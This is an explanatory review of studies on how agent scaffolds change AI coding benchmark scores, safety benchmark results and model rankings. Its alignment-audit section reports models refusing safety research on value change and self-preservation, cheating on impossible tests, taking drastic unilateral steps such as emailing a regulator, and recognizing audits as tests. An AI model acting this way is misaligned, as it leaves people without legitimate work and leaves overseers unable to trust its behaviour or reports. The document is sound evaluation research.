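In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source agents, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. The 50 tasks came from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line problems such as repairing a broken Python installation. Each model-agent pair had one attempt per task, with a 15-minute limit. The system prompts were largely the same, but each agent kept its own tools and way of managing context.

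| Scaffold | Qwen: solved | MiniMax: solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

The largest difference between scaffolds is for MiniMax, which scores eight points lower in Goose than in OpenCode, with a 95% interval from 18 points lower to no difference. The paper's percentages imply that MiniMax solved 19 tasks in Goose and 23 in OpenCode, but its breakdown of failures lists 17 and 22, which would widen the gap to ten points.

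The token counts include failed attempts, so they estimate how many tokens a user needs for each success. OpenCode uses about 40 times as many tokens per success as Goose with either model.

Goose's token figures are hard to believe, however. For Qwen, they come to about 13,500 tokens per task over 18 turns, or 750 per turn, even though an agent normally resends the whole conversation each turn. Liu and Han measured the system prompt and tool descriptions alone at about 7,000 tokens in OpenCode and 800 in the much simpler mini-SWE-agent.

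Vats and Golev took Goose's token count from a single total that Goose reports, while for the other two agents they counted input, output and cached tokens. The ratio, which they consider robust because it compares totals, is reliable only if the totals cover the same things. If Goose's total covers just the last request, its real use could be roughly ten times higher, and the ratio would be closer to 4 than to 40. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands is more reliable because their tokens were counted the same way. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax.

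Liu and Han's cost figures are also evidence against a general factor of 40. On the hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest for Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash. A solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, though Claude Code did not solve detectably more tasks.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens, even though Claude Code's prompt and tool descriptions come to 16,600 tokens at every step. Mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104, and its conversation grew as it went. The scaffold that uses the fewest tokens with one model may therefore use many with another.

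Vats and Golev also report that each scaffold fails in its own way. By their count, OpenHands often declares a task finished when the tests still fail, whereas Goose and OpenCode never do. Vats and Golev conclude that users can trust OpenCode when it reports success. But they count such a failure only if the agent explicitly calls "finish" in the log. They put an agent that just stops after a wrong answer in a different category, so the zeros for Goose and OpenCode may only reflect how those agents end a run.

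### Terminal-Bench, Harbor and Terminus 2

The developers of Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark that Terminal-Bench Pro builds on, wrote their own agent because they doubted that commercial ones were good scientific instruments. Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) describes agents such as Codex CLI, Goose and Claude Code as not fully autonomous, since some often stop to ask the user for approval.

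The current version, described in Harbor's *Terminus-2*, never asks for help. Its only tool is a terminal session that stays open. The model works by sending keystrokes, so it can scroll through output or use a program with menus as a person would. When the context window is nearly full, the model summarizes the conversation in one call. In a second call, it sees only the summary and writes questions about what is missing. In a third, it answers those questions from the full history.

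Terminus 2 runs in Harbor, an evaluation harness that Merrill and Shaw (2025) announced in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*. Harbor's *Agents* describes two ways to connect an agent. An external agent runs outside the container and sends commands into it. An installed agent runs inside the container, unattended and with its own tools. Most of the agents Harbor supports are installed agents. A researcher can switch between Terminus 2 and Claude Code by changing one option in the command.

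Harbor calls Terminus 2 a "neutral test bed". No model developer owns it, but it suits some models much better than others. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists seven models that ran both in Terminus 2 and in their developer's own agent, on two versions of the benchmark.

| Model | Native scaffold, version 2.0 | Terminus 2, version 2.0 | Native scaffold, version 2.1 | Terminus 2, version 2.1 |
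|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.0% | 55.1% | 77.3% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 73.3% | 64.7% | 79.1% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.8% | 37.8% | 66.1% | 36.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 62.9% | 70.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9% | 48.0% | 58.5% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.3% | 63.0% | 67.1% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.4% | 51.7% | 56.9% | 54.2% |

On version 2.1, GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points when each runs in its native scaffold but trails it by 9.0 points when both run in Terminus 2. This reversal is far larger than any in the three-by-three grid.

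The gap for OpenAI's models seems to come mainly from time limits. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 could lower its score by up to 29.9 points, and that allowing more time per task closed the gap. The models could evidently do the work in Terminus 2, but not within the original limit. Terminal-Bench has since raised the limit to eight hours per task in version 4.0, and the strongest models now rarely run out of time.

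The table also shows that the better scaffold can depend on the benchmark version. Opus 4.6 did better in Terminus 2 on version 2.0 and in Claude Code on version 2.1. Between the two versions, Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Some had relied on outside software that later changed, some had limits too tight for a correct solution, and some had tests that didn't match the instructions. The repairs raised Opus 4.6's score by 12.1 points in Claude Code but only 0.9 in Terminus 2. Its lower score in Claude Code on version 2.0 might therefore have come from faults in the tasks rather than in the scaffold.

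The gaps are smaller for newer models. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, and Claude Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. Each score has a margin of about two points.

The first results Terminal-Bench published for version 3.0 used only commercial agents. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, Fable 5 in Claude Code and Grok 4.5 in Cursor's command-line agent. These results help a buyer choose between model-scaffold pairs, but Terminal-Bench also presented them in a chart titled "Pass Rate by Model" that doesn't name the scaffolds.

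### The harness card

To prevent this kind of confusion, Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to come with a "harness card", a standard seven-part description of the scaffold and its settings.

| Part of the card | Examples of what it records |
|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, network access, limits on time and steps |
| Tools | List of tools, format of error messages |
| Context | Size limit, summarizing, memory |
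| Scheduling | Agent loop, retries, stopping rule |
| Observability | Logs, checkpoints |
| Verification | Self-checks, tests, validation of the final answer |
| Governance | Permissions, points where a person must approve |

They also want model comparisons to use either a locked design, which gives every model the same scaffold, as Epoch AI does, or a factorial design that reports how much of the variation comes from the models and how much from the scaffolds.

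One objection the paper answers is that better models will make the scaffold unimportant. Zhang and colleagues reply that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved rather than removing them. This shows developers still find scaffolds useful, but it is weak evidence that they affect scores. Liu and Han's results support the objection, at least for bug fixing. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Removing Claude Code's editing tools, or using a release from a year earlier, changed the older Opus 5's result by no more than one task.

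The paper also rejects the objection that a single standard scaffold would be enough, because any standard involves choices that suit some models better than others, and companies have good commercial reasons not to adopt one. The results for GPT-5.4 in Terminus 2 support the first reason.

Scaffolds may change the order of the models as well as their scores. Zhang and colleagues cite their six reversals, which are poor evidence, and a search tool that reversed the order of two models on SWE-bench Pro. Terminal-Bench provides better evidence, because the gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 changed by 16 points from one scaffold to another, even if a time limit caused much of that change.

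The last objection is that separating a model from its scaffold is artificial, because people always use a model with some scaffold. According to the paper, this is true for someone choosing a product, but anyone who uses scores to rank models needs to know how much the scaffold contributed.

The card is worth adopting, but it doesn't by itself make two studies comparable, because it describes how the scaffolds differ but not how the difference affected the scores. Suppose one study reports that GLM-5.1 scores 56.5% in the improved scaffold, and another reports that Kimi K2.6 scores 1.5 points higher in the full scaffold than in the improved one. Even with complete cards for both studies, a reader might reasonably guess that GLM-5.1 would score 58% in the full scaffold, when it actually scored 65.5%.

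Going through the cards field by field wouldn't give a better estimate. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which sorts coding agents along 12 design dimensions, argues that nobody can evaluate them in isolation because the dimensions affect one another. A card also doesn't stop a developer from trying twenty scaffolds and publishing the best result, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not solve that problem.

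A card also describes how a scaffold should work, which may differ from how it worked in the test. In Liu and Han's offline sandbox, OpenCode's search tools initially failed because they download a program the first time they run. A card would still have listed the tools as available, so readers need the logs to find faults like this.

A complete card lets others try to repeat a run or test a new model under the old conditions. The paper's list of fields includes network access, but its sample card for the full scaffold leaves it out. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and in 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models they looked up the published fix. Liu and Han discarded those results and blocked the network.

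## Safety benchmarks run inside scaffolds

Scaffolds can change a model's capability scores by tens of points, so they might change its safety scores too. Developers usually measure properties such as bias and truthfulness by sending a model single questions without a scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether the results hold inside a scaffold. He preregistered his main study and analyzed 60,112 scored answers from six models: Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

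### Four benchmarks and three scaffolds

BBQ tests for social bias with questions about people in a short passage. Some passages don't contain the answer, and the model should then choose "unknown" instead of relying on a stereotype. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. A third test combines XSTest and OR-Bench to measure over-refusal, with 375 harmless prompts that an overcautious model might refuse and 125 harmful ones it should. In the sycophancy benchmark, a user describes their own views and asks for the model's opinion, and the model passes if it doesn't simply agree.

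Each model answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold gave the model a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt's text. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticized the first copy's answer, which the first copy could then revise once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split each question into sub-questions, answered them in separate calls and combined the results in a final call.

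The table shows the share of safe answers with a direct call and the change in each scaffold, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Direct call | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All four pooled | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

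### Equivalence within two points

Like Liu and Han in their comparison of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, Gringras used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. Before collecting data, he set the margin at two points, the smallest difference he thought could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.

He then tested two claims about each scaffold: that it lowers safety by at least two points, and that it raises safety by at least two points. A scaffold counts as equivalent to a direct call if both claims are rejected at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2 points.

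The interval was −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 for the multi-agent scaffold. Both intervals fell within the margin, so both scaffolds passed. Neither interval includes zero, so both effects were also statistically significant. The scaffolds probably do lower the pooled score, but by too little to matter. Both would have failed with a margin of one point, so it helps that Gringras fixed the margin in advance.

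The pooled result doesn't hold for each benchmark separately. Only four of the twelve combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed the same test. The multi-agent scaffold did 7.6 points worse on BBQ and 4.1 points better on TruthfulQA, and these changes largely cancel in the average. The pooled loss for the map-reduce scaffold also depends on which benchmarks are included. Without TruthfulQA, it would shrink from 7.3 points to about two.

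Some of these changes are also hard to interpret as changes in safety. The critic in the multi-agent scaffold had instructions to look for biased answers. Accuracy on BBQ questions fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer, and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when it did not. The models had become too cautious, which is a different problem from bias.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the wording of the critic's instructions matters more than the extra calls. Gringras gave all six models 300 BBQ questions in scaffolds that made the same four calls but used different instructions. The mildest instructions changed accuracy by at most four points. Aggressive instructions to check for bias lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2.

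On the over-refusal benchmark, a model that complied with every prompt, including the harmful ones, would score 75%, slightly above the average for a direct call. Map-reduce raised the score partly by reducing GPT-5.2's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 57.1% to 37.1%, which is a real improvement. But it also reduced Llama 4's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 94.4% to 83.2%.

### How map-reduce changed the questions

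Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce handles such questions oddly. A hypothetical question might ask what happens to swallowed chewing gum and offer four answers.

1. The model receives the question and its options, and splits it into sub-questions, such as "Can the body digest gum?" and "How long does food stay in the stomach?"
2. Separate calls, known as workers, answer one sub-question each. They see neither the original question nor the options, so they write a short answer in their own words.
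3. A final call receives the original question, the options and the workers' answers, and picks an option.

The workers in a map-reduce scaffold receive a different test from the one the benchmark's designers wrote. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of answer options in half of the questions that went into the first step, but in only eight of the 423 inputs that reached the workers.

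To see how much this mattered, he tested a version that gave every worker the options, using 100 questions from BBQ and 100 from TruthfulQA. He left out Gemini because too many of its answers were unreadable.

| Model | Direct call: safe answers out of 200 | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
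| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

For three of the five models, most of the loss disappeared. The new version also told the workers to consider the options, so that instruction may account for some of the improvement. Something else must explain the remaining losses, especially for Llama 4.

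The result also depends on how a programmer builds the scaffold. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce lost 28 points. A map-reduce chain built with the LangChain library, whose workers see the original question, lost four. Both would be described as map-reduce in a paper, so a disclosure such as the harness card that Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose would need to record which parts of the question each call receives.

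Anyone who runs these benchmark questions through this scaffold will get the 7.3-point drop, but the drop is only weak evidence that the models themselves became less safe.

### The effect of question format

Gringras also measured the effect of question format. Five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. In the open-ended format, they scored 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test included for comparison. The gaps also reflect a difference in grading, because a program read the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones.

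Format can also change which model ranks higher. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus 4.6 in the multiple-choice version (57.1% vs. 42.1%), but less often in the open-ended version (60.0% vs. 75.0%).

These results seem to conflict with the map-reduce experiment. Models did better on BBQ and TruthfulQA when they answered without options, yet hiding the options from the map-reduce workers lowered scores on both. This may be because map-reduce still ends in a multiple-choice answer, so the final call has to match several pieces of prose, written in reply to narrower questions, to a fixed list. The study doesn't test this explanation.

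Gringras concludes that how a study measures safety matters more, on average, than the scaffold, citing that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in individual answers and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the benchmarks were bound to explain a lot. They define safety differently and vary in difficulty, with direct-call averages from 33.8% to 90.8%.

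The scaffold's small share of the variation doesn't mean its effects are small. Individual answers are either safe or unsafe and vary greatly from question to question, so even a seven-point drop in one of four conditions accounts for only about half a percent of the variation. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffolds.

### Opposite changes on sycophancy

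Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by less than half a point, but its effect differed between models. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user. Gemini is missing because the provider had served an older Gemini model for these questions, and Gringras excluded the answers.

| Model | Direct call | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Change under map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
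| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Opus 4.6 fell from first place to third, while Llama 4 nearly tripled its score. The two changes differ by 35.6 points, with about 500 questions per model, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A company that relied on the average would expect map-reduce to have no effect on sycophancy and would be badly wrong about both models.

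The sub-questions may explain part of the contrast. Opus 4.6 mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions half the time, compared with a quarter for Llama 4. When Opus 4.6 did, it resisted agreeing with the user in only 18.7% of cases, compared with 46.0% otherwise. Splitting the question might therefore help a model that drops the user's views and harm one that repeats them. Gringras found this pattern after the fact with a keyword search, and the questions on which a model repeats the user's views may be harder anyway.

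Formatting also accounts for some of the loss. Under map-reduce, 5.7% of Opus 4.6's multiple-choice answers contained no readable choice and were counted as unsafe. Excluding unreadable answers reduces the model's loss across the three multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7.

### From answering questions to taking actions

The study covers only short questions about fairly mild harms. Its ReAct scaffold had no web access or files to edit, and the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. The near-zero effect of ReAct is therefore weak evidence about an agent that works on a company's code for hours.

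Gringras also built the test software largely with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Without its scores, the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. Excluding those scores can't show whether the prompts and answer-reading rules subtly suited Opus 4.6. To find out, another team would have to rebuild the software with a different model, as Gringras recommends.

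*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) raises the broader objection that a model answering a question about a situation has to predict what it would do there, and may act differently once it has real tools. The paper adds that training a model to behave well in one scaffold may not make it behave well in another.

Benchmarks that test agents' actions give mixed evidence on how much the scaffold affects safety results. *ShellBench* (2026) recorded 53,100 runs of agents on 100 everyday tasks, and 15.7% of the runs failed a safety criterion. Across 55 pairings of eleven models with scaffolds, the model explained 75.5% of the variation in failure rates and the scaffold explained 4.7%. Claude Code had the highest failure rate of the scaffolds and Codex the lowest, but the difference was only 3.0 percentage points.

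The 4.7% isn't comparable with Gringras's 0.5%, because *ShellBench* divides up only the variation between the averages of model-scaffold pairs, while Gringras includes all the variation between individual answers. Restricting his figures to the averages gives roughly 60% for the model, 20% for the scaffold and 20% for their interaction. Both studies therefore find that the model matters more than the scaffold. In *ShellBench*, the interaction and chance together account for about a fifth of the variation, considerably more than the scaffold does.

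Other benchmarks found larger effects for particular models. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested the agents OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes, and found that attacks on the same model could succeed more than four times as often in one scaffold as in another. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the scaffold matters more for the safety of stronger coding models, because weaker ones often cause harm whichever scaffold they use.

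A scaffold that makes an agent more capable can also give it more opportunities to do harm. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 completed more tasks in Codex than in OpenClaw but was less safe, because it took many more actions.

### Alignment audits inside Claude Code and Codex

Alignment audits test models for behavior such as sabotage, deception or resistance to shutdown. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic created and later handed to Meridian Labs, automates these audits with three models. An auditor model plays the user and invents a situation, the target model responds, and a judge model scores the conversation. *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' version for Inspect, comes with more than 170 starting scenarios.

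In a standard audit, the auditor writes the system prompt, makes up the tools and simulates their output. A capable target model may recognize that these look artificial, infer that it is being tested and behave better as a result. A realistic scaffold removes some of these clues.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, imitated Claude Code's prompt and tools after inspecting the requests it sends. They cast four models as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. They confirmed no sabotage by any model. A judge model flagged some runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to help, especially with research meant to change a model's values or reduce its self-preservation.

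On ordinary coding tasks, the tested models could barely distinguish these audits from real use of Claude Code. The best model identified the audit 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models still recognized the sabotage scenarios because the tasks were unusual, so the lack of sabotage is reassuring but not conclusive.

Souly and colleagues also found that a scaffold's reminders can affect refusals. When the Claude models declined the task in unattended runs, the auditor automatically sent messages telling them to continue, and after two or three of these a model would occasionally comply. Inspect's react() sends a similar message whenever a reply contains no tool call, so it could also lower a measured refusal rate.

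In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tested whether making an audit more realistic changes the target model's behavior. They gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, then showed a judge model pairs of conversations, one from an audit and one from real use. The judge mistook the audit for real use in 32.8% of pairs, up from 4.6% without these resources. When asked to fix code that had to pass an impossible test, the target model, Sonnet 4.5, cheated about as often as before. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more, but the uncertainty was large.

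Dish, a newer tool from Meridian Labs, runs the target model inside an actual product (Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI) with the product's own prompt and tools, while the auditor acts as the user. Like a bridge, Dish intercepts the product's model calls, which lets the auditor control what the target sees.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) compares Dish with standard Petri on 24 coding scenarios. Each target model had to pick the real conversation from a pair that also included an audit, and the table shows how often it picked the audit instead.

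| Target model | Standard Petri | Inside its developer's product |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% |

Only the increases for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant, and all the figures are far below 50%, the level at which audits would be indistinguishable from real use. The rate at which the models mentioned being tested stayed about the same.

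The models' behavior changed only a little. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges' score for concerning behavior rose from 0.31 to 0.41 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, rose slightly for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and fell slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The scores cover 24 scenarios and no human checked them, so they are weak evidence that a real product makes any model behave better or worse.

Ahlqvist and colleagues ran each model only in its own developer's product, so the results can't separate the model's behavior from the product's influence. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* recommends standard Petri for broad comparisons between models and Dish for assessing the threat from deployed coding agents. Capability evaluators face the same choice between a common scaffold and native ones.

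More realism can also change what an audit tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried a second method, in which a copy of the target criticizes each of the auditor's messages and the auditor rewrites the message to look more natural. Concerning behavior then rose for Sonnet 4.6 and fell for GPT-5.5. In the standard audits, GPT-5.5's score had come largely from drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, which it took when it found documented wrongdoing and had nobody to turn to. The rewritten audits no longer created that situation, so the lower score doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would act differently in it.

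## How many scaffolds a model ranking needs

Changing the scaffold can reorder models, so an evaluator who can test with only one or two scaffolds needs to know how well a ranking would hold with others. Hardy and colleagues estimated this in October 2026 from about 30,000 existing runs, nearly all from HAL. They used generalizability theory, a statistical framework that the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963 to study the reliability of tests.

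### From examiners to scaffolds

Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, explain the theory with a clinical exam in which examiners watch medical students deal with several cases and with people playing patients. If one examiner is strict with everybody, the marks fall, but the students' order stays the same as long as that examiner marks them all. If an examiner instead favors confident students, the order changes. Having the same person mark more cases won't correct this, so the exam needs more examiners.

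In this theory, examiners, patients and cases are facets, meaning conditions that could have been different. A student's universe score is the average they would get over all exams of the same kind. Researchers estimate how much of the variation in marks comes from each facet, then calculate how many examiners or cases a future exam would need.

In agent evaluations, models take the place of students, and tasks and scaffolds are facets. A model's universe score is the average score it would get over all similar tasks and scaffolds.

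### The reliability formula

Hardy and colleagues treat the log odds that a model solves a task as a sum of effects:

log odds = overall level + task + model + scaffold + (model × task) + (task × scaffold) + (model × scaffold)

Each effect varies around zero, and its variance measures how much it matters. If the variance of the model effect is 1, a model one standard deviation above average solves 73% of the tasks that an average model solves half the time.

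| Variance component | What it measures | Can it change the ranking of models? |
|---|---|---|
| Model (M) | How much models differ across all tasks and scaffolds | Yes, this is the signal |
| Scaffold | How much a scaffold raises or lowers all models | No |
| Task | How much tasks differ in difficulty | No |
| Task × scaffold | How much a scaffold helps on particular tasks, whatever the model | No |
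| Model × scaffold (MS) | How much better some models fit some scaffolds | Yes |
| Model × task (MT) | How much better some models do on particular tasks | Yes |
| Residual (R) | Chance in a single pass-or-fail result | Yes |

When two models run in the same scaffold, the scaffold's main effect cancels out of the comparison, but any difference in how well the models fit the scaffold remains. Task difficulty also cancels out if both models attempt the same tasks.

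With n tasks and k scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking is

reliability = M / (M + MT/n + MS/k + R/(n × k))

Adding tasks averages out a model's luck with particular tasks, so n divides MT. It doesn't average out the model's fit with the scaffold, because the same fit helps or hurts the model on every task in that scaffold, so only k divides MS.

Suppose M, MS and MT are all 1. R is π²/3, or about 3.29, because the curve is logistic. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, the denominator is 1 + 0.02 + 1 + 0.066, or about 2.09, so the reliability is 0.48.

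| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.50 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.86 |
| Unlimited | 4 | Unlimited | 0.80 |

An evaluator with 200 runs per model gains almost nothing by spending them on 200 tasks in one scaffold, and a lot by spreading them over four scaffolds. (Setting up a scaffold also takes work, which the table ignores.)

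A reliability of 0.48 is also the expected correlation between two studies of the same models that each use one scaffold and their own 50 tasks. If the effects are normally distributed, two such studies would rank a randomly chosen pair of models in opposite orders about a third of the time. With four scaffolds in each study, this would happen 22% of the time.

These figures apply to claims about how models perform across scaffolds in general. If a claim covers only the scaffold tested, a model's fit with that scaffold counts as signal, so one scaffold is enough, and 50 tasks give a reliability of 0.96.

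### Results for nine benchmarks

The HAL data covers 29,923 runs by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues counted a model run at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. They calculated one reliability for ranking models and another for ranking model-scaffold pairs. The second treats both the scaffold's main effect and the fit between model and scaffold as signal.

The last column below shows roughly how many scaffolds a model ranking would need for a reliability of 0.8. It applies the formula to the published estimates and isn't from the paper.

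| Benchmark | Ranking pairs | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks | Scaffolds needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 1 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 1 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 3 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 4 |
| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 7 |
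| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 9 |
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 18 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 23 |

The benchmarks rank pairs of model and scaffold very reliably. The choice of tasks is unlikely to mislead a buyer choosing among the pairs on HAL's leaderboards, provided the buyer's own tasks resemble those in the benchmarks. Conclusions about the models alone are much less reliable on most of the benchmarks. Unlimited tasks would raise their reliability by at most 0.10, on TAU-bench Airline, and by almost nothing on Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks.

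The figures for ranking models appear to assume a single scaffold. On GAIA, for example, the published figure is 0.318, which is closer to the paper's variance-based estimate for one scaffold (about 0.34) than to its estimate for two (0.51). The low figures therefore describe the usual practice of testing in one scaffold, and they would rise if evaluators averaged over several.

The paper also estimates inter-scaffold reliability, the expected correlation between two scaffolds' results for the same models on the same tasks. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. GAIA is at about a third and SWE-bench Verified Mini at about a half. The low value for Online Mind2Web makes sense, since which scaffold did better there depended on the model's developer.

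*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) ranks agents, each of which is a model paired with a scaffold. Across eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds, a small subset of tasks predicted the order of new agents well, even when their scaffolds differed from those of earlier agents, though it predicted their scores badly. This agrees with the high reliabilities for pairs, but it doesn't show that models keep their order when the scaffold changes.

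### A large scaffold effect with a stable ranking

CORE-Bench Hard has the highest agreement between scaffolds, even though Claude Opus 4.5's score there rose from 42% to 78% when it was run with Claude Code. Hardy and colleagues estimate that scaffolds account for 18.0% of the variation in results on this benchmark, models for 11.3% and the interaction between them for only 1.6%. The scaffold affects scores more than the model does, but mostly by shifting all models together. A ratio of scaffold variance to model variance, such as the 7.8 in the three-by-three coding grid, therefore can't show whether a ranking is stable.

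HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard has scores for 20 models in both CORE-Agent and the generalist scaffold. Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 both score nine points lower in the generalist, falling from 42% to 33% and from 18% to 9%. Across all 20 models, the correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.82, close to the paper's estimate.

Claude Code contributes only four of the leaderboard's 49 entries, all for Claude models, so it has little influence on the overall estimate. Among those four, the scores in Claude Code and CORE-Agent are practically uncorrelated. The high reliability of the whole leaderboard comes largely from its wide range of model scores, from 7% to 51% in CORE-Agent. Almost any working scaffold would separate DeepSeek R1 from Opus 4.1. Agreement about which of the top few models is best is likely to be much lower than 0.85. Similarly, in the paper's combined ranking,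 many neighboring models are about equally likely to be in either order.

A stable ranking also doesn't guarantee stable scores. Tavakol and Brennan distinguish relative error, which affects the order of students, from absolute error, which also affects whether a student reaches a pass mark. Absolute error includes the examiner's strictness, which corresponds here to the main effect of the scaffold. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks, the variance estimates for CORE-Bench Hard give a reliability of 0.88 for ranking models but only 0.37 for their absolute scores. In a separate analysis of the raw scores, Hardy and colleagues found absolute reliabilities near zero on several benchmarks.

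### More benchmarks at the same cost

A ranking of general ability has to hold for new kinds of tasks as well as new scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a test on one benchmark would have a reliability of about 0.44 for this purpose. Spreading the same number of tasks over HAL's nine benchmarks would raise it to 0.75, because a model's particular strength on one benchmark would affect the ranking less. Running all of HAL cost over $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

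Spreading tasks over several benchmarks doesn't replace testing in several scaffolds. If a model suits one scaffold on every benchmark, adding more benchmarks won't remove that advantage.

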